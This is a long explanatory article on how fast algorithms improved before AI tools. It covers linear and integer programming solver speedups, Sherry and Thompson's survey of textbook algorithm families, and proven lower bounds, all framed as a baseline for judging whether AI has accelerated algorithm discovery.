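# How fast algorithms improved before AI tools: rapid gains, sudden jumps and stalls

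## What algorithmic progress is and why a baseline is needed

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed result, with the hardware held constant. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an answer. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms, some of which need far less computation than others. A task can therefore get faster because engineers build a machine that performs more steps per second, or because someone finds an algorithm that needs fewer steps. In 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a body of senior scientists who advise the US president, wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council based this claim on data from a single kind of program,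 the linear solver.

The dispute matters in practice now that AI systems help design algorithms. Nobody can tell whether these systems have sped up progress without knowing how fast algorithms improved before, and the council's example shows how easily one impressive number can mislead.

### The example behind the claim

The example came from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin who works on optimisation. It concerns linear programming, which means choosing quantities to minimise a cost or maximise a profit when the objective and all the constraints are linear. An early problem was to find the cheapest diet that would meet a soldier's nutritional needs. It had 77 unknowns and 9 constraints, and solving it in 1947 took 120 man-days on hand-operated desk calculators (Grötschel, 2014, *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*).

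*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of Sherry and Thompson's study, reproduces the passage that the council relied on. A production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The factors multiply because running time is the number of steps divided by the number the machine performs per second.

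Those 82 years seem to be extrapolated from a test that Bixby (2015) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. In November 2002, Robert Bixby, who founded the solver companies CPLEX and Gurobi, began running the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. It took 29.8 days to solve a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower machines of 1988 gives almost exactly 82 years. Bixby does not make this connection himself, but the match is too close to be a coincidence.

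Bixby adds that the algorithm was the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The gain apparently came from a better implementation of an old method, so "algorithmic progress" has to include implementation as well as new mathematics.

The model was also an unusually favourable case. In his 2014 lecture, Grötschel cites Bixby's survey of real-world linear programs, in which algorithms contributed a speedup of 3,300 times and machines 1,600 times between 1988 and 2004. The algorithmic gain was therefore about twice the machine gain, compared with 43 times for the single model. "Vastly exceeded" is hard to defend, even for linear programming.

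### Counting steps instead of seconds

A program's running time is specific to the machine and input used, so computer scientists often prefer to count its steps and study how the count grows with the input size, n. This growth is the algorithm's asymptotic time complexity.

Sorting a list shows what is at stake. Bubble sort goes through the list comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order, then goes through it again, up to n times. That makes about n² steps. Merge sort splits the list into halves, splits the halves again until only single items remain, and then merges the pieces back together in order. Each round of merging touches every item once, and there are about log₂ n rounds, so the total is about n log n. For a million items:

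- bubble sort needs about 1,000,000² = 1,000,000,000,000 steps;
- merge sort needs about 1,000,000 × 20 = 20,000,000 steps.

A machine that performs a billion steps per second would finish the first job in about 17 minutes and the second in a fiftieth of a second, a ratio of roughly 50,000. By one measure that Sherry and Thompson cite, computer hardware has improved by the same factor since 1978, so for a list of this length, changing the method gives about the same speedup as four decades of hardware progress.

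In the usual notation, bubble sort is O(n²) and merge sort is O(n log n). The O means that the number of steps is at most some constant multiple of the expression. The notation omits constant factors and smaller terms. Sherry and Thompson give the example of a sorting routine that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 for a thousand filenames, which is written as O(n²). This shorthand is convenient but occasionally misleading, since a method with a better exponent and an enormous constant can be slower at every input size anyone needs.

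The size of the gain also depends on the problem size, n. Moving from n² to n log n saves a factor of about 100 on a thousand items, 50,000 on a million and 33 million on a billion. A figure for a scale-dependent improvement like this means little without the problem size.

### From a total gain to a yearly rate

Records cover different spans of years, so comparing them requires a common unit. Let G be the total gain, the old amount of computation divided by the new, and let T be the number of years it took. Then

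yearly gain = G^(1/T) − 1

doubling time = T / log₂ G

The doubling time is the time it takes for the computation needed for a fixed result to halve. For Bixby's production-planning model, algorithms improved by a factor of 43,500 in 15 years. Since log₂(43,500) is about 15.4, the computation needed halved about 15.4 times, which gives a doubling time of 15 / 15.4 = 0.97 years. The yearly gain is 43,500^(1/15) − 1, or about 104 percent.

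Mixed-integer programming is a harder variant of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline schedules. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, reports that solvers for these problems became about 6.4 million times faster between 1991 and 2023, not counting gains from faster computers.

| Series | Years | Total gain | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
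|---|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning model, software only (Bixby) | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 104% | 12 months |
| Linear programming, software only (Grötschel) | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% | 16 months |
| Machines, same comparison (Grötschel) | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 59% | 18 months |
| Mixed-integer programming, software only (Grötschel) | 1991–2023 | 6.4 million | 63% | 17 months |

The totals and spans are those of the named lectures; the two right-hand columns follow from the formulas.

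An average of this kind can hide a change of pace because it treats growth as steady compounding. Bixby put the mixed-integer gain at a factor of just over 1.1 million between 1991 and 2015, or 1.8 a year. If the later total of 6.4 million continues the same series, the gain over the remaining eight years was slightly less than sixfold, or about 25 percent a year, with a doubling time of just over three years. The long-run average of 63 percent a year is therefore probably too high a baseline for judging the solvers of 2026.

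Whether algorithms improved faster than hardware also depends partly on which years of hardware progress are counted. Sherry and Thompson base their hardware baseline on results from 1978 to 2017 on SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed. The 50,000-fold gain over those 39 years averages about 32 percent a year, well below the 59 percent for machines in the table.

### Growth, jumps and stalls

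*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews earlier work on linear programming, game playing, deep learning and other fields, and finds that some stagnated while others improved rapidly. The record includes fast growth, sudden jumps and long stalls, each of which makes it harder to show that AI has sped up a field.

Mixed-integer programming is the best example of fast growth. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that, on a benchmark of 1,892 problems with hardware held fixed, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years. At that rate, a solver nearly twice as fast as last year's is normal. Someone who measures progress only from the day an AI tool arrives will see impressive gains and may credit the tool with a trend that was already under way. According to the paper, the curve is smooth partly because it pools many problems of varying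 difficulty, so progress on any one of them may not be steady.

A jump is a single improvement that accounts for a large share of all the progress on a problem. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports one in the mixed-integer record, an almost tenfold speed-up between two successive versions of a commercial solver, which Bixby dates to 1998. The new version added cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published an algorithm based on them forty years earlier. If a coding assistant had gone on sale in 1997, it would have appeared to cause the speed-up.

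Tracking more problems makes it more likely that an ordinary jump will be mistaken for an effect of AI. If jumps occur at random, independently, and on average once every twenty years for each problem, a given problem has about a 10 percent chance of jumping in a two-year window. The chance that at least one of seven problems jumps is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50 percent. A commentator who looks only at the problem that jumped would therefore see an apparent acceleration in about half of two-year windows, even without AI.

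Stalls can also make a baseline misleading. In 2015 Bixby wrote that linear programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004. He also recalled that in the mid-1980s people thought linear programming software had gone about as far as it could, but the large gains in the table came after that. A decade of little progress is therefore weak evidence about the next one. If an AI system revives a stalled problem, any gain will look like an enormous acceleration because the earlier rate was close to zero.

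Mathematicians have proved that any sorting method that works by comparing items needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort already achieves that. Neither people nor machines can improve on this asymptotically, so progress on the problem cannot accelerate. Sherry and Thompson found little or no improvement in roughly half of textbook algorithm families, and some of those may be finished problems like this one. Including finished problems in a test of AI's effect would make a real acceleration elsewhere look smaller.

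### When the period before AI ends

A baseline also needs an end date, and no single date will do for every field.

One candidate for the end of the pre-AI period is 2022, when AlphaTensor, a system built by the AI company DeepMind, found new schemes for multiplying small matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). That date is reasonable for this narrow problem, but it doesn't apply even to the most closely related one, lowering the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an analysis by an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, humans proved every improvement to the exponent so far. The pre-AI period for that problem therefore had not ended by the latest record, set in 2024.

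The arrival of coding assistants marks an earlier and much blurrier boundary for practical software. They spread gradually, and a programmer who uses one to try ten variants of a routine may never mention it. METR raises this problem for the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on fixed hardware. Progress there sped up from September 2025, and METR considers it conceivable that uncredited AI use explains some of it. In the development of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, METR found only one change credited to a language model, a July 2026 patch that made the program 0.6 percent faster. Dating the boundary by credited AI use therefore gives a different date for each project, and the credits are surely incomplete.

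METR highlights January 2026, "for concreteness", as the point at which effects of AI might become observable in public data. That is a sensible date to look for a change in the trend, but the baseline should end earlier because AI had already contributed to algorithmic progress by then. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one matrix operation in the training of its Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Including such gains in the baseline would raise it and make a later acceleration harder to detect.

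It is safer to end each field's baseline before the first plausible AI contribution and to treat the years from then to January 2026 as mixed. This loses no baseline data for the matrix exponent, but it leaves almost no baseline from the speedrun contest, because the contest's 2024 progress came after coding assistants were common.

### What each kind of evidence holds fixed

The evidence on rates of progress before AI tools comes from methods that hold different things constant, so their results are not interchangeable. Surveys of published algorithms fix the problem and count worst-case steps, leaving out hardware. Proofs of limits also fix the problem, but they cover every possible algorithm for it, including undiscovered ones. Long record tables fix a target or a set of rules, such as beating a given chess opponent, and often let hardware and effort vary. Sherry and Thompson add that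 chess ratings lack the exact problem statements and verifiably optimal answers that their own survey requires. Reruns of old software, such as Bixby's, fix the machine and the test problems. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compares new solvers on twenty-year-old computers with old solvers on new ones. It acknowledges that the separation between software and hardware is never perfect, because programmers write for the hardware they have and chip designers attend to the programs people run. For neural networks, researchers fix a level of performance and use statistical methods to estimate, from many past training runs, how much computation it required at different dates. Ablation experiments fix everything in a training run except one component, which researchers remove or replace to measure its contribution.

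## Surveys of textbook algorithms: how often and how much they improved

People cited linear programming in the debate because its gains were unusually large, so it could not show how much algorithms typically improve. Sherry and Thompson needed problems that nobody had chosen for their gains, and therefore took them from textbooks. They compared the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 recurring subfields, including combinatorics, cryptography, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subfield they selected one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s. Newer subfields had no early textbooks, so the total was 57. They included a problem if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper had addressed it, which excluded classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. They then searched journals, theses, course material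 and Wikipedia for later methods, and collected data from more than 1,137 papers.

The collection contains 113 algorithm families, with about eight algorithms in each. The survey counts an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the family's best asymptotic time complexity in the worst case (on the least favourable input). First algorithms and improvements together number 276. Subtracting the 113 first algorithms leaves 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family, so only about one in five of the later algorithms was an improvement.

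The first algorithms in these families also varied widely in speed. In 31 percent of the families, the first algorithm took exponential time or worse, so each additional item multiplied the work. A famous example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. For such problems, even 100 items can be too many for a modern computer. Another 50 percent of the families started at n² or a higher fixed power of n. The remaining 19 percent started at n log n or better, which left little room for improvement.

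### From a better exponent to a speed-up

To compare a change such as n² to n log n with hardware improvements, Sherry and Thompson choose a problem size n, divide the number of steps in the old algorithm by the number in the new one, and convert the ratio into a yearly rate with the same compounding formula as for the solvers. As with sorting, the result depends heavily on n. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total gain is about 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million.

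Some conventions affect the results. Problem size, n, means the size of the whole input. For two N × N matrices, n is N², so schoolbook multiplication, which takes N³ steps, counts as n^1.5. For graphs, which have both points and connections, the ratio between the two comes from published studies of the problem. A move from one exponential algorithm to another counts as no gain, on the grounds that the problem remains too large to solve. Three families had early and late algorithms too different in form to compare, so the rates cover 110 families.

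### A jump in detail: the maximum subarray

The maximum subarray problem is to find which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander of Brown University came across a two-dimensional version while studying patterns in images, and simplified it to a single list to understand its structure.

Brute force tries every start and every end and adds up the numbers in between. There are about n²/2 such pairs and each sum takes up to n additions, so the steps grow as n³. Extending the previous sum by one number, instead of starting again, reduces this to n². Michael Shamos, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, reached n log n by splitting the list in half. The best run lies in the left half, in the right half or across the middle, and the program searches each half by splitting it in the same way.

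Jay Kadane, a statistician at the same university, found a method that needs only one pass through the list. The best run can't begin with a stretch whose sum is negative, because cutting that stretch would raise the total. The program therefore keeps a running sum from left to right, resets it to zero whenever it falls below zero, and records the highest value so far. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −9, 2, the running sum goes 3, −2, then restarts at 4 and continues 3, 9, 0, 2. The answer is 9, from the run 4, −1, 6.

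| Method | Year in the database | Growth | Steps for a million numbers | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Grenander | 1977 | n² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| Shamos | 1978 | n log n | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| Kadane | 1982 | n | 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds |

The dates and growth rates come from Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)*, an entry in the public database that accompanies the survey. The two right-hand columns are calculated from them. The total gain is a factor of a trillion, compared with the 50,000-fold hardware gain from 1978 to 2017. The growth rate could not improve further, because any method has to read every number at least once. The database lists two more linear methods, from 1982 and 1989, but neither counts as an improvement.

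The database's dates are less certain than they look. It dates the step from n log n to n to 1982, but *The Maximum Segment Sum Problem* quotes an account from the computer scientist Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* that places it earlier and says it took only days. In that account, Grenander described the problem to Shamos in 1977, Shamos found an n log n method overnight, and a few days later Kadane heard about it at a seminar and designed the linear method "within a minute". Kadane (2023), in *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Sub-Array Problem*, places the seminar in the late 1970s and adds that Bentley's published version differs in one detail from the one he had proposed. He also recalls that Shamos and Bentley had been struggling to show that no method could beat n log n, which his own method does.

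The average yearly rate of improvement depends heavily on which years are counted. Sherry and Thompson treat every year since 1940 as one in which an existing family could have improved, which suggests that their averages include the years after a family's last improvement. If so, the trillion-fold gain averages 93 percent a year from 1977 to 2019. Counting only the years to 1982 gives about 25,000 percent a year. Both averages are correct, but neither describes a typical year, because the family made all its progress by 1982 and none between then and 2019.

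### How much the families gained

Just under half of the families show little or no improvement, even for very large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In most of these fast-improving families, a polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of n, replaced an exponential one.

Optimal binary search trees are an example. A search tree stores items so that a program can find any of them by a short series of comparisons, and the optimal tree puts the most frequently sought items near the top. Finding it by comparing every possible tree takes exponential time. According to Sherry and Thompson, Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ in 1971, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n in the same year. In fact, Knuth's method takes n² steps, and Hu and Tucker's solves only a special case. These errors hardly change the rate of improvement,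 because the differences between these polynomials are small compared with the drop from exponential time. For a thousand items, 2ⁿ has 302 digits, while n² is a million.

Most families lie between these extremes or at the bottom, and their gains depend on problem size:

| Problem size | Median gain per year | Doubling time at that rate | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
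| 1 thousand | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

The hardware baseline is an improvement of about 32 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. The median algorithm family improved faster than that only at problem sizes above about 1.06 trillion. The presidential council's claim that algorithms had outrun processors "in many areas" is true in a weak sense, since 30 or 43 percent of families is a good many, but it is wrong about the typical algorithm. For a million items, 70 percent of the families failed to keep up with hardware.

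The 43 percent figure may also overstate the practical gains. Replacing an algorithm that takes n³ steps with one that takes n² is a billionfold improvement for a billion items. But the faster algorithm still needs 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 32 years on a machine that performs a billion steps per second, so few people would have run either one. Sherry and Thompson count such gains as zero when both algorithms are exponential but include them when both are polynomial. The results for a million items are a safer guide to what users gained.

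The median also needs care, because nearly half the families are close to zero. The middle of the distribution falls at the edge of that group, so a somewhat different choice of problems could move it a long way. The only available comparison is with an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, which divided the same literature into 128 families instead of 113 and found identical medians of 6, 15 and 28 percent, with 17, 30 and 45 percent of families ahead of hardware. So the results don't depend much on how the researchers divide problems into families. But both versions use the same textbooks, so the comparison cannot test whether textbooks are a fair sample.

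MIT News wrote that 43 percent of families in the study had "year-on-year improvements" at least equal to those from Moore's Law, the trend towards denser and faster chips. That wording suggests steady growth, but a family that improved only once or twice in its history did not improve every year, even if its average annual rate was high.

### Fewer improvements after the 1970s

In the 1970s researchers started 23 new algorithm families and improved 34 percent of those already known. Both figures fell in later decades. The earlier draft, which used a different grouping, gives 25 new families and 30 percent of known families improved for the 1970s, with the same decline afterwards.

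Without help from AI, a given family should improve about once every 24 years, assuming that improvements arrive at random and 34 percent of families improve within ten years. This is close to the earlier illustration of one jump every twenty years. At that pace, about nine of the 113 families would improve in any two-year period. At a quarter of that rate, about two would. A single improvement to a textbook problem, even one found by an AI system, is therefore not evidence of an unusual period.

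Large changes in complexity are rarer. For each year from 1940 to 2019, Sherry and Thompson calculated the share of families in one complexity class that moved to another, then averaged the shares. A family at n³ had a 1.55 percent chance per year of dropping to n², or a wait of about 65 years. The chance of dropping from n² to n was 0.5 percent per year, or a wait of 200 years. These waits apply only to those particular transitions, since families at n² could also improve by less, for instance to n log n.

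Part of the drop in new families comes from the survey's method. Problems take time to enter textbooks, so one first posed in the 2010s had little chance of appearing in a survey published in 2021. The drop in improvements to known families is better evidence of a real decline, because the researchers searched the literature for these improvements directly. But the rate is a share of all known families, including any that have already reached their best possible complexity. As more families reach that point, the share falls even if work on the others goes as well as before. Lower bounds are needed to tell how many have reached it.

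### What the method counts and what it misses

Counting only the worst case gives researchers a clear standard, but it can miss the progress users care about most. Kadane mentions the simplex method for linear programming, which performs badly on specially constructed inputs but very well on the enormous problems people solve in practice. The gain on Bixby's production-planning model, the example that prompted the survey, came from better implementations of that method. They didn't change its worst case, so the gain would count as no improvement in the survey.

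The zero-gain convention can also hide large improvements on problems that remain exponential. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops that researchers solved exactly, using 136 years of processor time and analysis tailored to that one instance. Every known exact method still takes exponential time in the worst case. For 20 stops, trying all orderings means checking about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, whereas a 1962 method that takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n stops needs some 420 million. The convention counts this gain of several billion-fold, on a problem of useful size, as zero.

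These omissions make the survey's rates too low. Large hidden constants in the newer algorithms could make the rates too high, so Sherry and Thompson checked for them. Only 11 percent of the papers they surveyed state how many steps the algorithm takes, so they worked out the number from the pseudocode in the papers. Counting sort, for example, is O(n), and its pseudocode contains four loops that each run through the list, which makes 4n steps. They could do this for both the first and the last algorithm in 65 percent of families. For a million items, including the constants barely changed the gains. Where a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one, the constants fell by 28 percent on average.

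This is a good check for the families it covers, but the other 35 percent may well be worse. Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that complicated algorithms are both harder to count and more likely to have large constants. They give the example of matrix multiplication, where a method that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990 and the methods that followed it have such large constants that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation. These methods still count as improvements.

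The selection of problems for textbooks probably biases the survey's improvement rates in both directions. Textbooks tend to include problems with an elegant history of improvement, which would raise the rates, and basic problems that researchers settled long ago, which would lower them. They cover little industrial software. The survey is therefore a reasonable baseline for judging claims about textbook problems, but a poor one for judging an AI system that makes a company's scheduling program 20 percent faster.

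### Memory, parallel machines and approximate answers

The survey also excludes work on using less memory, splitting computation across many processors, and accepting approximate answers. Later studies by the same MIT research group cover each of these, using the same or nearly the same problems.

In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied auxiliary memory, the working space an algorithm needs beyond its input and output. They extended the list to 118 families by resolving some ambiguous classifications. In nearly 80 percent of the families, no later algorithm improved on the memory use of the first, while about half of families made little or no progress in speed.

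Much of the difference is probably because memory use had little room to improve. The best known algorithm for 84 percent of the problems already needs memory that grows no faster than the input. Researchers may also have had little interest in saving memory, since only 14 percent of the papers that introduced an algorithm analysed its memory use. *The Space Race* (Rome, 2023), the thesis behind the study, reports that Rome's team had to derive memory use themselves for 638 of more than 800 algorithms. Because few researchers were trying to save memory, the 80 percent is not a measure of how hard it is to save.

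Where memory use did improve, it improved faster than the access speed of DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory, which has risen by only about 3 percent a year since 2000. Most of the improving families also outpaced the growth in DRAM capacity, about 24 percent a year. But gains in speed and memory can conflict. In 17 percent of families, no single algorithm is best at both, and this share has risen by about 1.8 percentage points per decade. For the maximum subarray problem, Shamos's method was faster than its predecessors but needed slightly more memory, so programmers had to choose between speed and memory until Kadane's method beat all of them on speed without using extra memory.

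Parallel algorithms produce an answer sooner by carrying out many steps at once. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, finds that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. For the maximum subarray problem, Algorithm Wiki lists parallel methods from 1995 and 2014 whose running time grows only as log n. With enough processors, a million numbers take a small multiple of 20 rounds instead of a million steps. The processors must still read all million numbers between them, so the total computation does not fall. Parallel speed-ups therefore don't count as algorithmic progress, and the number of processors limits them. Li and colleagues put the typical gain at 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and about a million times on a supercomputer. Tontici also finds that most new parallel algorithms, like most new sequential ones, fail to improve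 the complexity of their problem.

Approximation does reduce the total computation, but it changes the result. An approximation algorithm has a guaranteed limit on its error, for instance that a route will be at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. For the travelling salesman problem, an algorithm with that guarantee takes about n³ steps for n stops and can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Many approximation algorithms let the user choose the error, though greater accuracy takes more time. Some problems are hard even to approximate. In the set cover problem, where the goal is to find the smallest selection of sets that together contain every item, theorists have strong reasons to think that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the best one.

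Li and colleagues examined 332 approximation algorithms for the same 118 problems. About a fifth of the problems had become substantially faster to solve approximately. Sixty had no approximation algorithms to examine, often because the answer is yes or no and cannot be approximated. Between a quarter and a third of the intractable problems, those for which theorists expect no fast exact algorithm, became approximately solvable in polynomial time. The share of all problems solvable in linear time rose from 35 to 43 percent.

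The distribution resembles the one for exact algorithms but is more lopsided. When Li and colleagues spread each gain over the years since the problem's first algorithm, 85 to 90 percent of problems show no noticeable speed-up from approximation, several show more than 1,000 percent a year, and few fall in between. Finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network is among the problems with no noticeable speed-up. Allowing an error of up to two links reduces the running time by only a fractional power of n, and exact algorithms sometimes later match savings this small.

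### Did progress come in waves?

Li and colleagues conclude that progress has come in waves, with exact sequential algorithms peaking in the 1970s and parallel algorithms in the 1980s, while approximation algorithms "continue to grow". Researchers in these three areas were reducing, respectively, the steps needed for an exact answer, the time needed to reach it with many processors, and the steps needed for a good enough answer. A count of exact sequential improvements alone would show the field slowing down after the 1970s, even though many researchers were making other kinds of progress. Sherry and Thompson suggest that approximation may have drawn people away from exact algorithms, or that the slowdown in exact algorithms pushed them towards approximation, and the timing fits both explanations.

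The evidence for the first two waves is fairly strong because it comes from dated improvements to a fixed set of problems. Approximation looks less like a wave. It has brought improvements to about 8 to 12 percent of the problems in every decade since the 1970s, with no clear rise. That is well below the 34 percent of known families that exact algorithms improved in the 1970s. The growth has mainly been in the total number of approximation algorithms. The estimates for the 2020s are partly a projection, since Li and colleagues assume that the rest of the decade will follow the path of the 2010s.

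## Proven limits: which algorithms can still improve

Progress slowed after the 1970s, perhaps partly because researchers had already found the best possible algorithms for many problems. Checking this requires a lower bound, which is a number of steps that every algorithm for a problem must take, including algorithms nobody has invented yet. An algorithm that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor is asymptotically optimal, meaning that no other algorithm's step count can grow more slowly as the input gets larger.

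The easiest lower bounds come from the need to read the input, as with the maximum subarray problem. Sorting also requires at least n steps for this reason, but merge sort takes n log n, so this argument cannot settle whether a faster method exists.

### Why sorting takes n log n comparisons

Suppose a program sorts a list using only comparisons between two items. Three items can be in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and the program must distinguish all six because each needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders. Any such program therefore needs a third comparison for some lists of three.

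For the general proof, theorists draw all possible runs of the program as a decision tree. Each branching point is a comparison, and each endpoint is one final order. A tree that is k comparisons deep has at most 2ᵏ endpoints, and n items have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Therefore

2ᵏ ≥ n!, which gives k ≥ log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n

Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs fewer than 20 million, so no other comparison method can reduce that worst-case count by more than about 8 percent.

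### Edit distance: a limit that depends on a conjecture

Nobody has a proof of this kind for edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. PREDICTION becomes PREDILECTION with two insertions, so the distance is 2. Biologists use it to compare DNA sequences.

The standard method for computing edit distance fills in a table with a row for each letter of one string and a column for each letter of the other. Each entry is the distance between the two strings up to that point, and the program computes it from three neighbouring entries. Two strings of n letters therefore take about n² steps. The fastest exact algorithm, from 1980, improves this only to n²/log² n. *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (Backurs and Indyk, 2014) cites an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes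 with the table method would take about 95 years.

They also give a reason why nobody has done much better. A substantially faster algorithm for edit distance would also give a substantially faster algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of setting N true-or-false variables so that they meet a list of conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ᴺ attempts. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that no algorithm for the general problem can replace the 2 with a smaller number, such as 1.9.

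The argument has two steps:

1. Split the variables into two halves and list all 2^(N/2) settings of each half. For every setting, write a row of digits with one digit per condition: 0 if the setting already meets the condition and 1 if it does not. Two half-settings solve the whole problem if their rows never have a 1 in the same place. Checking all pairs takes about 2ᴺ steps, so nothing has been gained yet. But a method that could search two lists of L rows in L^1.9 steps would need only 2^(0.95N), and SETH would be false.
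2. Turn each row into a short string, and join the strings from each half into one long string. Backurs and Indyk design the short strings so that a compatible pair has a slightly smaller edit distance than an incompatible one. The distance between the two long strings then reveals whether any compatible pair exists.

The second step was difficult because edit distance adds up the edits across all the short strings. If rows that clash in ten places needed more edits than rows that clash in one, the extra edits could hide the single compatible pair. Backurs and Indyk therefore gave each pair of short strings a second way to line up, which takes a fixed number of edits, so that every incompatible pair needs the same number.

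An algorithm that computed edit distance in n^1.9 steps would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the difficulty of the satisfiability problem. The main evidence for SETH and for the hardness of edit distance is that decades of research have produced no faster algorithm for either problem. The link between them still adds support, because such an edit distance algorithm would have to succeed where research on both problems has failed. According to *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends*, a 2015 paper, refuting SETH would also prove a new limit on what certain small circuits can compute.

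Experts have been wrong about such limits before. In the 1950s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires at least about n² steps, and he later started a seminar to prove it. Within about a week, Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that takes about n^1.59 steps.

### How many textbook problems are finished

*A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a master's thesis that Thompson supervised, searched the literature for lower bounds on the survey's 113 algorithm families. The best known algorithm is optimal in 64 percent of them. In another 15 percent, the best known algorithm's steps divided by the lower bound grow more slowly than n. Only 7 percent of families improved in the 2010s, and Liu suggests that many of the others could not improve further.

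A rough calculation supports much of this explanation. In the thesis, 33 percent of known families improved in the 1970s, one point lower than in the published survey. If that rate still applied to the 36 percent of families that are not yet optimal, about 12 percent of all families would improve in a decade. Finished problems would then explain the fall from 33 to 12 percent, and something else would explain the fall from 12 to 7. This probably overstates the effect of finished problems, because some were already finished in the 1970s, so the rate among the rest must have been higher than 33 percent.

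The 64 percent also depends on how Liu treats the hardest problems. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, the conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Liu counts the best known algorithm for such a problem as optimal when it takes exponential time. This is a loose use of "optimal", because even if the conjecture is true, one exponential algorithm can be far faster than another. The several-billion-fold gain for a travelling salesman with 20 stops was an improvement of this kind.

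In Liu's breakdown, 50 families have matching polynomial bounds (32 at n, 12 at n log n and 6 at n²), and 22 have two exponential bounds. Together these are 72 of the 113 families, or 64 percent.

This probably explains why later summaries by the same group disagree. The abstract of a keynote talk, *Algorithm Improvement*, gives the share as "nearly two-thirds", which matches Liu's figure. Li and colleagues write "around half", citing the thesis and a 2023 working paper. Without the 22 exponential families, the other 50 make up 44 percent of all families, or 55 percent of the non-exponential ones. Either could be described as around half, although the working paper may also have revised some of the bounds. Half is the better estimate for judging how much room AI has to improve algorithms, because exponential algorithms can still become much faster.

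Only 15 percent of the lower bounds depend on an unproven conjecture, either P ≠ NP or SETH, but every bound proved after the 2000s does.

Families with a sublinear gap may still have room for large improvements, although Liu describes them as very nearly optimal. A gap of √n, for example, is sublinear but leaves room for a thousandfold improvement with a million items. The open gap in matrix multiplication is also sublinear when n is the size of the input.

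Individual entries in Liu's table need checking too. For more than half of the families, the only lower bound is the trivial one that comes from reading the input or a similarly simple argument. That bound rules out further improvement when the best algorithm is linear, but otherwise it means only that nobody has proved a stronger one. Liu lists this trivial bound for finding the longest common subsequence of two strings, although Backurs and Indyk cite later work that proves a quadratic bound assuming SETH. For maximum flow, Liu lists a quadratic bound, but if n is the size of the input, as the thesis specifies, an algorithm from 1998 had already beaten it. The bound presumably belongs to a harder version of the problem. A few such errors hardly change the overall percentages, but they make the table unreliable for deciding whether the algorithms for a particular problem can still improve.

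### Two gaps that closed after decades

The maximum flow problem is to find how much can pass through a network from one point to another when every link has a limited capacity. An algorithm must read all m links, but for sparse networks the best algorithms long took about m^1.5 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Researchers reached that exponent in the 1970s for links of equal capacity, and in 1998 for links of any capacity.

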